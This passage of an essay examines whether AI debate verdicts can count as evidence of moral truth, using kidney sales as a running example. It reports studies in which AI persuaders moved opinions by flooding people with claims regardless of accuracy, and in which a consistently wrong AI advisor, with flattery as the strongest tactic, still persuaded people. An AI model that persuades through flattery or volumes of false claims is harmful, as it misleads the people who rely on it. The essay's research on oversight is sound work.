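The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, prepared for eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching did not improve their results by more than chance might explain. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those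 who talked to a person.

The AI system's advantage extended to raising money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI systems' advantage in the policy conversations to how much they could write. The systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

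Inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so, but the people they talked to could hardly tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

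Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar weakness with questions about physics, probability and logic. Each person had five short conversations with the same AI advisor, which argued for an assigned answer each time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the advisor 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, an advisor that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Arguing for the truth gave an advantage only when people were already confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

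A judge of moral debates gets no such feedback on her verdicts, so she cannot learn which debater tends to lead her to wrong ones. At most, she may discover that a debater has made a factual error, such as misquoting a study of kidney sellers, and trust that debater less afterwards.

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues gave the persuader an opponent, so their results do not show that debate fails. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an opponent kept many judges from giving up a correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with more persuasive debaters, as supporters of debate would hope. But in both experiments, a text or scientific source could expose a false claim. An opponent may protect the judge less in a dispute about whether poverty undermines consent, where there may be no such source.

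Length limits would help somewhat. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, and Carro and colleagues asked for about 200 words, so a debater could not overwhelm the judge with claims. But the coached human debaters moved opinion by almost ten points with messages of about 60 words, so short statements can still be very persuasive.

### Repeating a debate and returning to the question later

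None of these studies tests whether a settled verdict on a moral question stays the same after a new debate with new evidence or arguments, and none compares a short moral debate with a longer one on the same question. Some of their results are still relevant to whether a verdict would last.

For each question, Carro and colleagues ran debates with several pairs of debaters, collecting 12 verdicts when the debaters spoke in turn and 24 when they wrote at the same time. In both formats, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time. A verdict that stays the same when the debaters change is better evidence than a single verdict, because it doesn't depend on one debater's skill. But the same model judged every debate. When single consultants argued for each side in separate sessions, the judge still chose the same side 78 per cent of the time, which suggests that it often had a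 preference no consultant could change. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a large part. Some of the dilemmas were also fairly clear-cut, so the judge may have been consistent on those because one side had a much stronger case.

Wang and Koch tested whether models would keep a planted answer after reading an argument for the answer they originally preferred. Seven of the eight models kept between 26 and 47 per cent of the planted answers they had adopted, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept 86 per cent. Wang and Koch call this path dependence, meaning that the final answer depends on the order in which arguments and experiences arrive. Their test is an imperfect example, because the prompt containing the counterargument also repeated the planted answer. Even so, the models kept these answers after a challenge, although they had initially been given no reason for them. So if a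 verdict on kidney sales survives one objection, that is only weak evidence that it would survive the rest.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. People can lose an opinion without hearing a better argument, since they forget what they heard and go back to what their friends think. But a judge's verdict on kidney sales minutes after a debate may differ from the one they would give six months later.

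## Whether moral inquiry would converge

A judge who changes her mind about kidney sales six months after a debate may change it again. If people kept investigating, they might all settle on one lasting answer, keep changing their minds forever, or divide into two camps that can each answer everything the other says. To a realist, which of these would happen matters only for what people can find out, but on the end-of-inquiry account it decides whether there is anything to find out. Misak holds that truth does not vary between people, cultures or times. So if the belief that kidney sales are wrong would last in one society and fail in another, however well both inquired, then on this account there is no truth about whether they are wrong.

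Convergence means that inquirers who start with different beliefs reach the same stable answer. It doesn't require everyone to agree. People who agreed from the start have not converged, and neither have people who agree only while someone makes them.

### Mistakes that inquiry can correct

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue against expecting convergence, but they also give reasons to expect it. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Other people reason badly from principles they share with their opponents, and would see the mistake if someone pointed it out. For example, someone who opposes kidney sales only because the surgery is risky, but praises unpaid donors who take the same risk, needs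 another reason or a different conclusion. If most moral disagreements are of these two kinds, people who keep correcting their errors should come to agree more.

Ignoring testimony is another mistake that inquiry can correct. Defenders of the slave trade told the British Parliament that captives crossed the Atlantic in comfort. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography (1789) described the stench below deck and captives jumping into the sea. In the United States, some listeners thought enslaved people sang because they were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1845 that it was hard to imagine a greater mistake, because enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy.

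The case for slavery depended more on ignorance than the case against it. Many defences of slavery failed once people took the testimony of enslaved people seriously, while opponents of slavery had heard the slaveholders' case at length and could answer it. This gives some reason to expect that inquirers with very different starting beliefs would reject slavery if they listened to everyone involved.

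### Agreement that came from pressure

Almost everyone now rejects slavery, but inquiry may not have persuaded them all. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many countries abolished it under pressure from Britain. Brazil, for example, banned the import of enslaved people in 1831 after signing a treaty with Britain, but traders kept bringing them in, and Brazilians came to describe such laws as "for the English to see". The imports largely stopped only after British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850 and Brazil passed a second law.

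Agreement that starts as compliance can become sincere. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone who looked only at their present opinions could not tell that the change began with pressure rather than argument.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may suit industrial economies or help countries that want to trade with one another. Their spread may also reflect who happened to industrialise first and who won the major wars. None of these causes would reliably lead people towards beliefs that survive inquiry. We also judge the change by the values it gave us, so it is not surprising that we regard it as progress.

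Even sincere agreement may not last, because people have done so little moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. And many past reforms came about because the victims protested, which chickens and people not yet born cannot do.

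These arguments show that later agreement is weak evidence of convergence, but they don't rebut Douglass's argument against slavery. Anyone can examine that argument today without a navy to enforce its conclusion. The reversals in the history of abolition are also weaker evidence against convergence if argument did not cause them. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802 with an army rather than a better argument. So the history supports the limited conclusion that inquiry tends to eliminate moral views that depend on not listening to certain people.

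The same caution applies to the laws on kidney sales. Nearly every country bans such sales, and Iran is the best-known exception. Many governments introduced bans after the World Health Organization and transplant doctors campaigned for them, so the laws are not the results of many separate inquiries. A defence of kidney sales that ignored sellers' testimony would probably fail in the end, as defences of slavery did. But both sides of the present dispute can quote sellers, and inquiry might correct every factual error on both sides without bringing them to agree.

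### Values with no mistake behind them

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that people could correct every error and still have different values. Dale and Saad (2024) summarise her 2006 argument in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Natural selection did much to shape human values, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. If those truths were independent of our attitudes, our values would be extremely unlikely to match them. Street therefore adopted a form of constructivism on which moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. On this view, if human beings had evolved to have different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too.

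"In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (Street, 2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", who know all the relevant facts and whose values fit together perfectly. Derek Parfit invented one who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Monday. Allan Gibbard's example is a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Most people feel that these characters must be making a mistake. Street argued that a perfectly coherent eccentric would not be making one, because what matters to someone depends on the values he starts with.

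Such people may be harder to imagine than they seem. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a point Street made about Parfit's example. If the man starts to care about his pain when Tuesday arrives, he will regret the operation he scheduled, and his earlier and later selves will be in conflict. Caligula has no such conflict, because he enjoys other people's suffering every day.

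A pragmatist can reply that Caligula's indifference to his victims' pain doesn't refute the view that hurting them is wrong, just as the defenders of slavery who would never change their minds don't refute the view that slavery is wrong. Caligula will say that his victims' pain is no objection to his own view. To reject his reply, the pragmatist must rely on a standard for what counts as an objection that Caligula doesn't share. This may seldom matter in practice, since human beings evolved together and care about many of the same things. But the pragmatist may have to accept that moral truth is what would survive inquiry by creatures like us, and that other creatures could inquire just as well and reach different conclusions.

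### Reflection with many endpoints

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) shows how a single person's reflection might lead to different values. Carlsmith examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, for example someone with your character who had all the relevant information. But there are many ways to idealise a person. If you learned the same facts and had the same experiences in a different order, you might become someone with different values.

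This is path dependence, and a simple model shows how it can arise. Suppose a woman hears two stories of hardship from kidney sellers and two of success. Each hardship story moves her one step towards thinking that the sales are wrong, and each success story moves her one step the other way. Once she is two steps from the middle, she dismisses any story against her view as untypical. She therefore ends up opposed to the sales if she hears the hardship stories first and in favour if she hears the success stories first, although the four stories are the same.

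Her mistake was to stop listening, and a pragmatist would tell her to keep inquiring. Carlsmith's examples are harder because they contain no obvious mistake. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If there is no independent truth about what he should value, it is hard to say which description is right.

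The end-of-inquiry account has the same difficulty. Local persuasion is supposed to fail under further scrutiny, but a debater might change a judge so thoroughly that she would approve of the change however long she examined it. If another judge, after a different debate, would approve just as firmly of the opposite change, each judge's conclusion survives her own scrutiny. The account then requires that the two judges' experiences can be brought together. Wright's definition needed the same condition to prevent opposite claims from both having lasting warrant.

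Carlsmith thinks different versions of a person might still agree about a lot, so he doesn't conclude that every answer is equally good. Very few of them, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he thinks people can't always look to an idealised self for the answer, and have to decide for themselves what kind of person to become.

### Living without convergence

Some AI researchers prefer not to assume convergence. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence" that they find in much work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems suitable goals. According to this axiom, rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of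 beliefs, values or plans. Leibo and colleagues compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, disagreement is permanent. Their paper's title comes from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt and denied that it brings people closer to a deep truth. Leibo and colleagues think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, so AI systems should learn to act appropriately in communities with different norms. They also think that trying to find and impose a single correct set of values could become coercive.

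Leibo and colleagues cite disagreements that persist despite more education, more information and more time to think. Like past agreement, this is weak evidence about the end of inquiry, because nobody has observed people inquiring under anything like the conditions in the axiom. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and discussion could resolve some disputes, and say that people should study empirically whether humanity's conversation leads to truth. Their theory is most convincing as advice on how to live together in the meantime. A legislature can plan for lasting disagreement about kidney sales while people investigating the question hope, as Peirce thought they must, that it has an answer.

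The comparison with geometry does not apply to the end-of-inquiry account. Someone designing a legal system can choose whether to assume convergence, but under the end-of-inquiry account, a moral question has a true answer only if some answer would survive inquiry, regardless of what anyone assumes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely, though they do not rule out assuming it. If moral realism is true, inquiry might lead everyone to the same beliefs, but these could be so strange that people would refuse to act on them, or even to learn about them. If there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, people must still decide, as they reflect, how much weight to give their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices "free parameters" and see no reason why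 people with different starting points would all choose the same way.

They ask whether people would agree on how to bring about something close to the best possible future, including which kinds of minds to create and which experiences those minds should have. Two people who both came to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter might still disagree about that. Deciding whether kidney sales are wrong requires much less agreement. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares most about autonomy can both conclude that a scheme that deceives its sellers is wrong.

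People who never converge can also bargain. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. Similarly, opponents of kidney sales might accept compensation for donors' lost wages if supporters accepted a ban on brokers. Both sides could be satisfied with the resulting law for centuries, but that would not be evidence that either side was right about kidney sales.

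### When shared evidence brings opinions together

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when shared evidence must produce agreement. It concerns two people who start with different opinions, see the same endless series of observations, and update their probabilities correctly. Their opinions about the future will converge provided they "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

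More exactly, let P and Q be Ann's and Ben's probabilities for everything they might observe. Suppose that Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0, so Ann rules out nothing that Ben considers possible. Let *d*ₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event after *n* observations. According to the theorem, Ben assigns probability 1 to *d*ₙ approaching 0. If Ben also rules out nothing that Ann considers possible, she too should be certain that their forecasts will merge.

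The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that Ben and Ann gave to the observations so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a positive number. If their forecasts kept differing, the ratio would keep changing, because new observations would keep fitting one person's forecasts better than the other's.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, gives an example with a coin that also works for kidney sellers. Suppose researchers ask sellers, ten years after the operation, whether they regret it. Before the first interview, Ann thinks there is an 89 per cent chance that a seller will say yes, and Ben thinks there is an 11 per cent chance. After *n* interviews in which *k* sellers say yes, their probabilities for the next seller are:

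Ann: (8 + *k*) / (9 + *n*)

Ben: (1 + *k*) / (9 + *n*)

The table shows what happens if 65 per cent of sellers say yes.

| Sellers interviewed | Sellers who regret it | Ann's forecast for the next seller (%) | Ben's forecast for the next seller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89 | 11 |
| 20 | 13 | 72 | 48 |
| 100 | 65 | 67 | 61 |
| 600 | 390 | 65 | 64 |

The order of the interviews makes no difference, because the formulas depend only on the totals. But if Ben had been certain from the start that no more than half of all sellers regret the operation, his forecast could never have risen above 50 per cent, and the two forecasts would not have converged.

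The theorem's measure, *d*ₙ, is stricter than the forecast for the next seller because it covers every future event, including whether the long-run share of regretful sellers will settle above or below 65 per cent. In QuantEcon's simulation, with a true rate of 65 per cent, *d*ₙ fell from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 observations. By QuantEcon's approximation, *d*ₙ ≈ 5.85/√*n*, reaching 0.05 would take about 13,700 interviews. Ann and Ben each gave probability zero to a rate of exactly 65 per cent, so the merging in this simulation follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem instead.

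By the end, Ann and Ben agree about what sellers will say. The theorem doesn't imply that they will agree about whether the sales are wrong, because they don't observe wrongness.

### When it drives them apart

Now suppose that Ann and Ben are both undecided about *p*, the claim that it is wrong to let people sell a kidney. They listen to sellers say whether they are content with their decision. Ben takes these reports at face value. He expects 80 per cent of sellers to say they are content if the sales are acceptable and 40 per cent if they are wrong. Ann thinks poor people in a harmful market learn to make the best of what it does to them, while sellers in a harmless one would feel free to complain. She therefore expects 80 per cent to say they are content if the sales are wrong and 40 per cent if they are acceptable.

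If 80 per cent of the sellers say that they are content, the two move steadily apart.

| Sellers heard | Content sellers | Ann's probability for *p* (%) | Ben's probability for *p* (%) | Both forecasts that the next seller is content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 84 | 16 | 74 |
| 10 | 8 | 97 | 3 | 79 |
| 20 | 16 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 80 |

Ann and Ben make the same forecast at every stage, so the conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds from the beginning. They agree about which reports are possible. But Ann rules out a world in which 80 per cent of sellers stay content and the sales are acceptable, while Ben rules out one in which 80 per cent stay content and the sales are wrong. More reports will only make each of them more certain.

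Nielsen and Stewart (2018), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show exactly when this happens. Let E be the evidence, and suppose that neither person is certain and that Ann's probability for *p* is at least as high as Ben's. Then E pushes them further apart if and only if:

P_Ben(E | *p*) / P_Ben(E | not-*p*) < 1 < P_Ann(E | *p*) / P_Ann(E | not-*p*)

Ben thinks the evidence is less likely if *p* is true, and Ann thinks it is more likely. Neither has to be reasoning badly. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that if the condition in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is relaxed slightly, an ideally rational person must be certain only that she and the other person will either agree in the end or polarise.

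A little open-mindedness does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is right about how to interpret the reports. If 80 per cent of sellers go on saying they are content, Ann's probability for *p* will approach 90 per cent and Ben's will approach 10 per cent. Neither probability will move past that point, because the reports alone cannot show whose interpretation is correct.

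They need another kind of evidence. Douglass could explain what the songs meant because he had sung them himself. Similarly, researchers could ask sellers who have since escaped poverty whether they were content at the time or had only said so. This would help if Ann and Ben agreed on what each answer would show. If they didn't, they would need further evidence that they interpret the same way. Misak can reasonably hope that such evidence exists in most human disputes, but no theorem guarantees it.

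### Agreement caused by similar training

Two AI debaters and an AI judge might agree about kidney sales because they have all considered the evidence well, or because developers trained them on much of the same text and rewarded the same kinds of answers. In the second case, their agreement is spurious, since they started from the same beliefs and would have agreed whatever arguments the debate contained.

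Studies of factual questions give reason to worry that AI models could converge on the same wrong answers. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

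The evidence on moral judgements is more mixed. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed at first on about two-thirds of the posts, all of which had divided human readers. If readers are evenly split between two verdicts, two picked at random will agree only half the time. But "Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas" (2025), by the same researchers, found little agreement between seven models on more than 10,000 posts from the forum, although each model was fairly consistent with itself.

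Models that reach different verdicts may still revise them in similar ways. If most AI judges share the resistance to distant positions that Wang and Koch found, a panel of them could agree to keep an existing rule on kidney sales without finding a flaw in the case against it.

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence that they are right when it results from similar training. Suppose each of three judges has a 70 per cent chance of giving the answer that would survive inquiry. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93 per cent. If similar training makes them act as a single judge half the time, the probability falls to about 76 per cent. If they always act as a single judge, the second and third verdicts add no information, and the probability is 70 per cent.

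Models with similar training can still share a correct answer. They have learned from text that includes Equiano, Douglass and two centuries of argument about slavery, so when they all condemn slavery, they may be repeating the result of real human inquiry. But people carried out that inquiry, and each additional model that agrees adds little evidence that its result will last.

### If some questions have no answer

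Misak accepts that inquiry may fail to converge on some moral questions, since she treats bivalence as only a hope. Even if no answer to the general question about kidney sales would survive inquiry, people could still find narrower truths, such as that it is wrong to let lenders demand a kidney as security for a loan.

This reply protects the account but could limit its use on difficult questions. If inquiry converges only where one side depends on ignorance or bad reasoning, then on this account there may be no truth in the disputes that divide careful, well-informed people. A realist will think these are the disputes where people most need there to be a right answer.

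Other pragmatists describe moral progress without an endpoint. John Dewey thought inquiry starts when something goes wrong in people's lives and ends when they put it right. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) he wrote, "Growth itself is the only moral 'end.'" Philip Kitcher, who follows Dewey, calls this progress *from* a problem rather than *to* a goal. Engineers can improve a telephone without any idea of the perfect telephone, and in Kitcher's view people improved their morality in the same way when they abolished slavery.

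In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argued that ethics began as a way for small human groups to deal with the conflicts that arose when members ignored one another's needs. He still allowed that a moral claim can count as true if progressive changes would lead people to adopt it and no further progressive change would lead them to drop it. This resembles Peirce's account, but Kitcher explains truth in terms of progress, so people can make progress even on questions where no answer would last in this way.

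People still have to agree about what the problem is. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher proposed that they consider the complaints of those who say they are suffering, and look for a solution that would emerge from a well-informed and sympathetic discussion among everyone affected. Ann may think the problem is that poverty drives people to sell their kidneys, while Ben may think it is that patients die waiting for a transplant. A legal kidney market might solve Ben's problem and make Ann's worse, so they would disagree about whether it was progress.

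But they need to agree on much less than the end-of-inquiry account requires. Both could consider a law against accepting kidneys as loan collateral an improvement, even if they would never agree on whether kidney sales are wrong. A debate about that law could reveal a complaint its supporters had overlooked, such as that of a debtor who can no longer get a loan, and people could change the law again in response.

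## Conditions and tests for treating a debate verdict as evidence of moral truth

A verdict for a claim is evidence that the claim would survive further inquiry only if judges favour claims that would survive more often than claims that would not. Suppose judges favour 80 per cent of the claims that would survive and 40 per cent of those that would not. Someone who was 50 per cent confident of a claim should then be about 67 per cent confident after a favourable verdict. If debaters learn to flatter judges so well that judges also favour 80 per cent of the claims that would not survive, a favourable verdict should not change her confidence.

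Nobody can measure either percentage for moral claims, because that would require knowing which claims survive. People can still examine how judges reached a verdict and what happens to it later.

### Scoring moral reasoning without an answer key

Researchers who evaluate AI systems' moral reasoning face the same problem, and since 2025 they have proposed several ways around it. One is to score the reasoning and ignore the conclusion. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for good reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a response identifies the people a decision affects. A language model checks which criteria a response meets. To test whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

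*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests whether a model can defend its verdict. Nine models gave verdicts in their own words on ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model identified the kind of argument each had used and asked the standard critical questions for that kind, such as how likely the consequences are when the argument is from consequences. Two judge models then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

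About 18 per cent of the defences failed on at least one count, mostly because a model hedged under questioning. Only 2 per cent contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not measure whether a model was right to narrow its claim. For example, someone who first condemns all kidney sales and later condemns only those that lenders force on debtors may have learned something.

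A third approach tests only a model's decisions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set four requirements. A model's decisions should stay the same when only the wording changes, should not swing back and forth as the stakes rise, should not resemble coin tosses, and should never favour an option that everyone involved thinks is worse. None of nine models met all four in three simulated jobs. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Even a good score doesn't show which answer is right, because when answering a customer's questions about data policies, one model nearly always gave the details and another usually withheld them, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80.

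*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found more stability in the moral considerations that models identify. Irrelevant material changed how many morally relevant features its eight models listed, but had little effect on the content of the lists. Models may identify the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards answers that help predict what other participants will say. It reports that the method resists deception better as the gap in ability between the "expert" and the participants widens, so weak supervision can be enough to evaluate strong models. That would be useful when judges are weaker than the debaters. But the method would also reward a prejudice that all the participants share, because it would help predict their answers.

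| Proposal | What it scores | Source of the standard | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | Considerations and steps of reasoning | Experts in moral philosophy | Whether the experts missed something |
| Henselmans and colleagues | Answers to critical questions | Known weaknesses of each kind of argument | Whether the model should have changed its mind |
| Libert and colleagues | Patterns in decisions | Four formal requirements | Whether the model is consistently wrong |
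| *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* | How well answers predict other answers | The other participants | Whether the participants share a mistake |

Critical questioning is the closest of these to the inquiry the pragmatists describe, because it exposes a verdict to objections. But its questions come from an existing list, and inquiry also has to allow for objections nobody has thought of yet. Six further conditions would make a debate's verdict better evidence of what would survive inquiry.

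### Verdicts stay open to challenge

If nobody may challenge a verdict, its survival is no evidence that it is true. Anyone with a new argument, new evidence or a complaint about the debate should be able to ask to reopen it. The organisers can publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant and how many verdicts change as a result.

If few verdicts change, they might be sound. But requesting a reopening might also take too much money or effort, or the organisers might be refusing the requests most likely to succeed. The organisers could check for such refusals by granting a random sample of the requests they would normally turn down. If those reopenings overturn verdicts as often as the others do, the organisers have been rejecting good challenges.

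### Challengers search widely and grow stronger

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate reliably favours the truth when there are enough rounds to cover every relevant feature. Real challengers first have to find those features. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked AI models to write their own criteria for the *MoReBench* dilemmas. Three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the criteria philosophers had written. In a closer comparison of 100 cases, eleven models listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out, and left out 2,542 that the philosophers had listed. These totals count the same point again for each model, so there were fewer distinct points. People and models still seem to overlook different things, which is a reason to use both as challengers.

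Organisers can estimate how much a search has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 considerations about kidney sales, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 per cent. If its 20 are also 80 per cent of everything there is to find, the total is 25, and the teams have found 23 of them. But teams that think alike will find many of the same considerations and will underestimate what they have missed. For example, two teams of economists might both fail to ask how a sale affects the seller's marriage.

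The organisers can measure whether challengers are getting stronger by planting mistakes in old debates and counting how many the challengers find each year. This test covers only the kinds of mistake people already know how to plant.

### The people affected give evidence

Misak's reason for hearing everyone's experience applies to debate, because testimony that organisers leave out might have overturned the verdict. After a debate about kidney sales, the organisers can show the record to sellers, patients and their families, and ask what is false or missing. They can then repeat the debate with their answers added to the record and count how many verdicts change.

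The organisers can also test the judge by removing all the sellers' testimony from a practice debate. A good judge should notice that it is missing and ask for it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists recognising gaps in information as one of five parts of moral competence.

These tests can mislead when the witnesses are unrepresentative. Sellers who died, moved away or kept the operation secret will not comment on the record. And if new testimony changes no verdicts, the judges may have ignored it, or it may have supported what they already thought.

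### Judges change their minds for reasons

In experiments, speaking order influenced AI judges and flattery influenced human listeners, though neither bears on whether kidney sales are wrong. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with Google DeepMind researchers and others on a plan for testing what AI systems respond to. Lying to a spouse may be acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not because it is Monday (UAB Reporter, 2026). A test should vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. In a debate about kidney sales, reversing the speaking order should not change the verdict, but replacing a willing seller with a threatened one should be able to change it.

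An AI judge that ignores speaking order may be no better at judging arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model by having it argue about dilemmas from classic novels and reward the arguments it judged best. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But the model still sided with the narrator about as often as before, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. Giving the original model four arbitrary worked examples reduced the effect of order more than training did, to 4.3 per cent.

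Asking judges for their reasons may not reveal how they reached their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all of 13 models used the language of mature moral reasoning, although some chose actions that did not match it. Henselmans and colleagues found that models used a different kind of argument in their public justification than in their reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This was true of every model for which they could compare the two.

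A better test is to ask whether the judge's confidence would change if her stated reason no longer applied. If she says that lenders' threats decided the matter, the organisers can ask how confident she would be if a law reliably prevented such threats. If she stays just as confident, the threats probably didn't persuade her. But a judge who knows her confidence is supposed to fall may say it has, in order to seem reasonable.

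### Debaters and judges are independent

Agreement between judges is weak evidence of moral truth if their similar training would have led them to agree anyway. Organisers can check how often judges make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, but on moral questions they can only compare the judges' agreement with the level expected by chance.

The two AI judges in Henselmans and colleagues' study agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time even if each had judged a random 18 per cent of the defences to have failed. People reviewed only the cases in which the judges disagreed, so a mistake that both judges made would have gone unnoticed. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) has a similar weakness, since it scores a model partly by how much of its reasoning other models accept as coherent.

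Disagreement among judges doesn't prove that they are usefully independent either. A judge who tosses a coin is independent of everyone else, but her verdicts are no evidence of moral truth. Judges may also make different mistakes in mathematics and still share a prejudice about selling organs.

### Results can overturn verdicts

People who act on a verdict learn things that no debater could have told them. Before a law on kidney sales takes effect, each side can write down how it expects the law to affect sellers' health and debts, and patients waiting for transplants. If the predictions behind the winning case fail, the organisers should reopen the verdict.

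The results are direct evidence about the facts, but people can still disagree about what those facts mean morally, as Ann and Ben did about sellers' reports of contentment. A country can also observe the results of only one policy at a time, so if it bans kidney sales, it will not find out how its own sellers would have fared under a legal scheme.

### An invented example

The following example is fictional, including its numbers. A legislature asks a commission whether it is wrong to let people sell a kidney. The commission chooses twelve judges by lot, and each hears a separate debate between two AI systems.

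In the first round, eight judges decide that the sales are acceptable. Twelve other judges hear the same debates with the speaking order reversed and every statement reworded, and seven of them reach the same verdict. Order and wording seem to make little difference. But nobody has noticed that brokers chose most of the sellers in the studies the debaters quoted.

A researcher asks for a reopening. She has traced 40 sellers through hospital records, and 14 of them say a lender demanded the kidney. The original judges hear new debates that include this testimony, and nine now decide the sales are wrong. All five who changed sides say the lenders were the reason. When the commission asks them to suppose that a law kept lenders away, three change back. The other two apparently had some further reason.

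For the third round, the commission appoints twelve new judges, including two former sellers and two patients waiting for a transplant, and uses debaters from a different developer. Seven judges decide that the sales are wrong. One judge proposes a narrower claim, that it is wrong to let people sell a kidney where lenders can demand the proceeds. The commission holds debates on this claim too, and eleven judges accept it.

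The legislature then permits a three-year trial in one region. A public agency pays the sellers, brokers are excluded, and lenders cannot seize the money. Opponents predict that at least 20 per cent of sellers will report pressure to sell, and supporters predict at most 5 per cent. Of the 200 people who sell a kidney, 22 (11 per cent) report pressure. Most of the pressure comes from relatives, which neither side had expected. The commission reopens both questions before another twelve judges.

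| Round | What is new | Judges who say the sales are wrong | Judges who accept the narrower claim |
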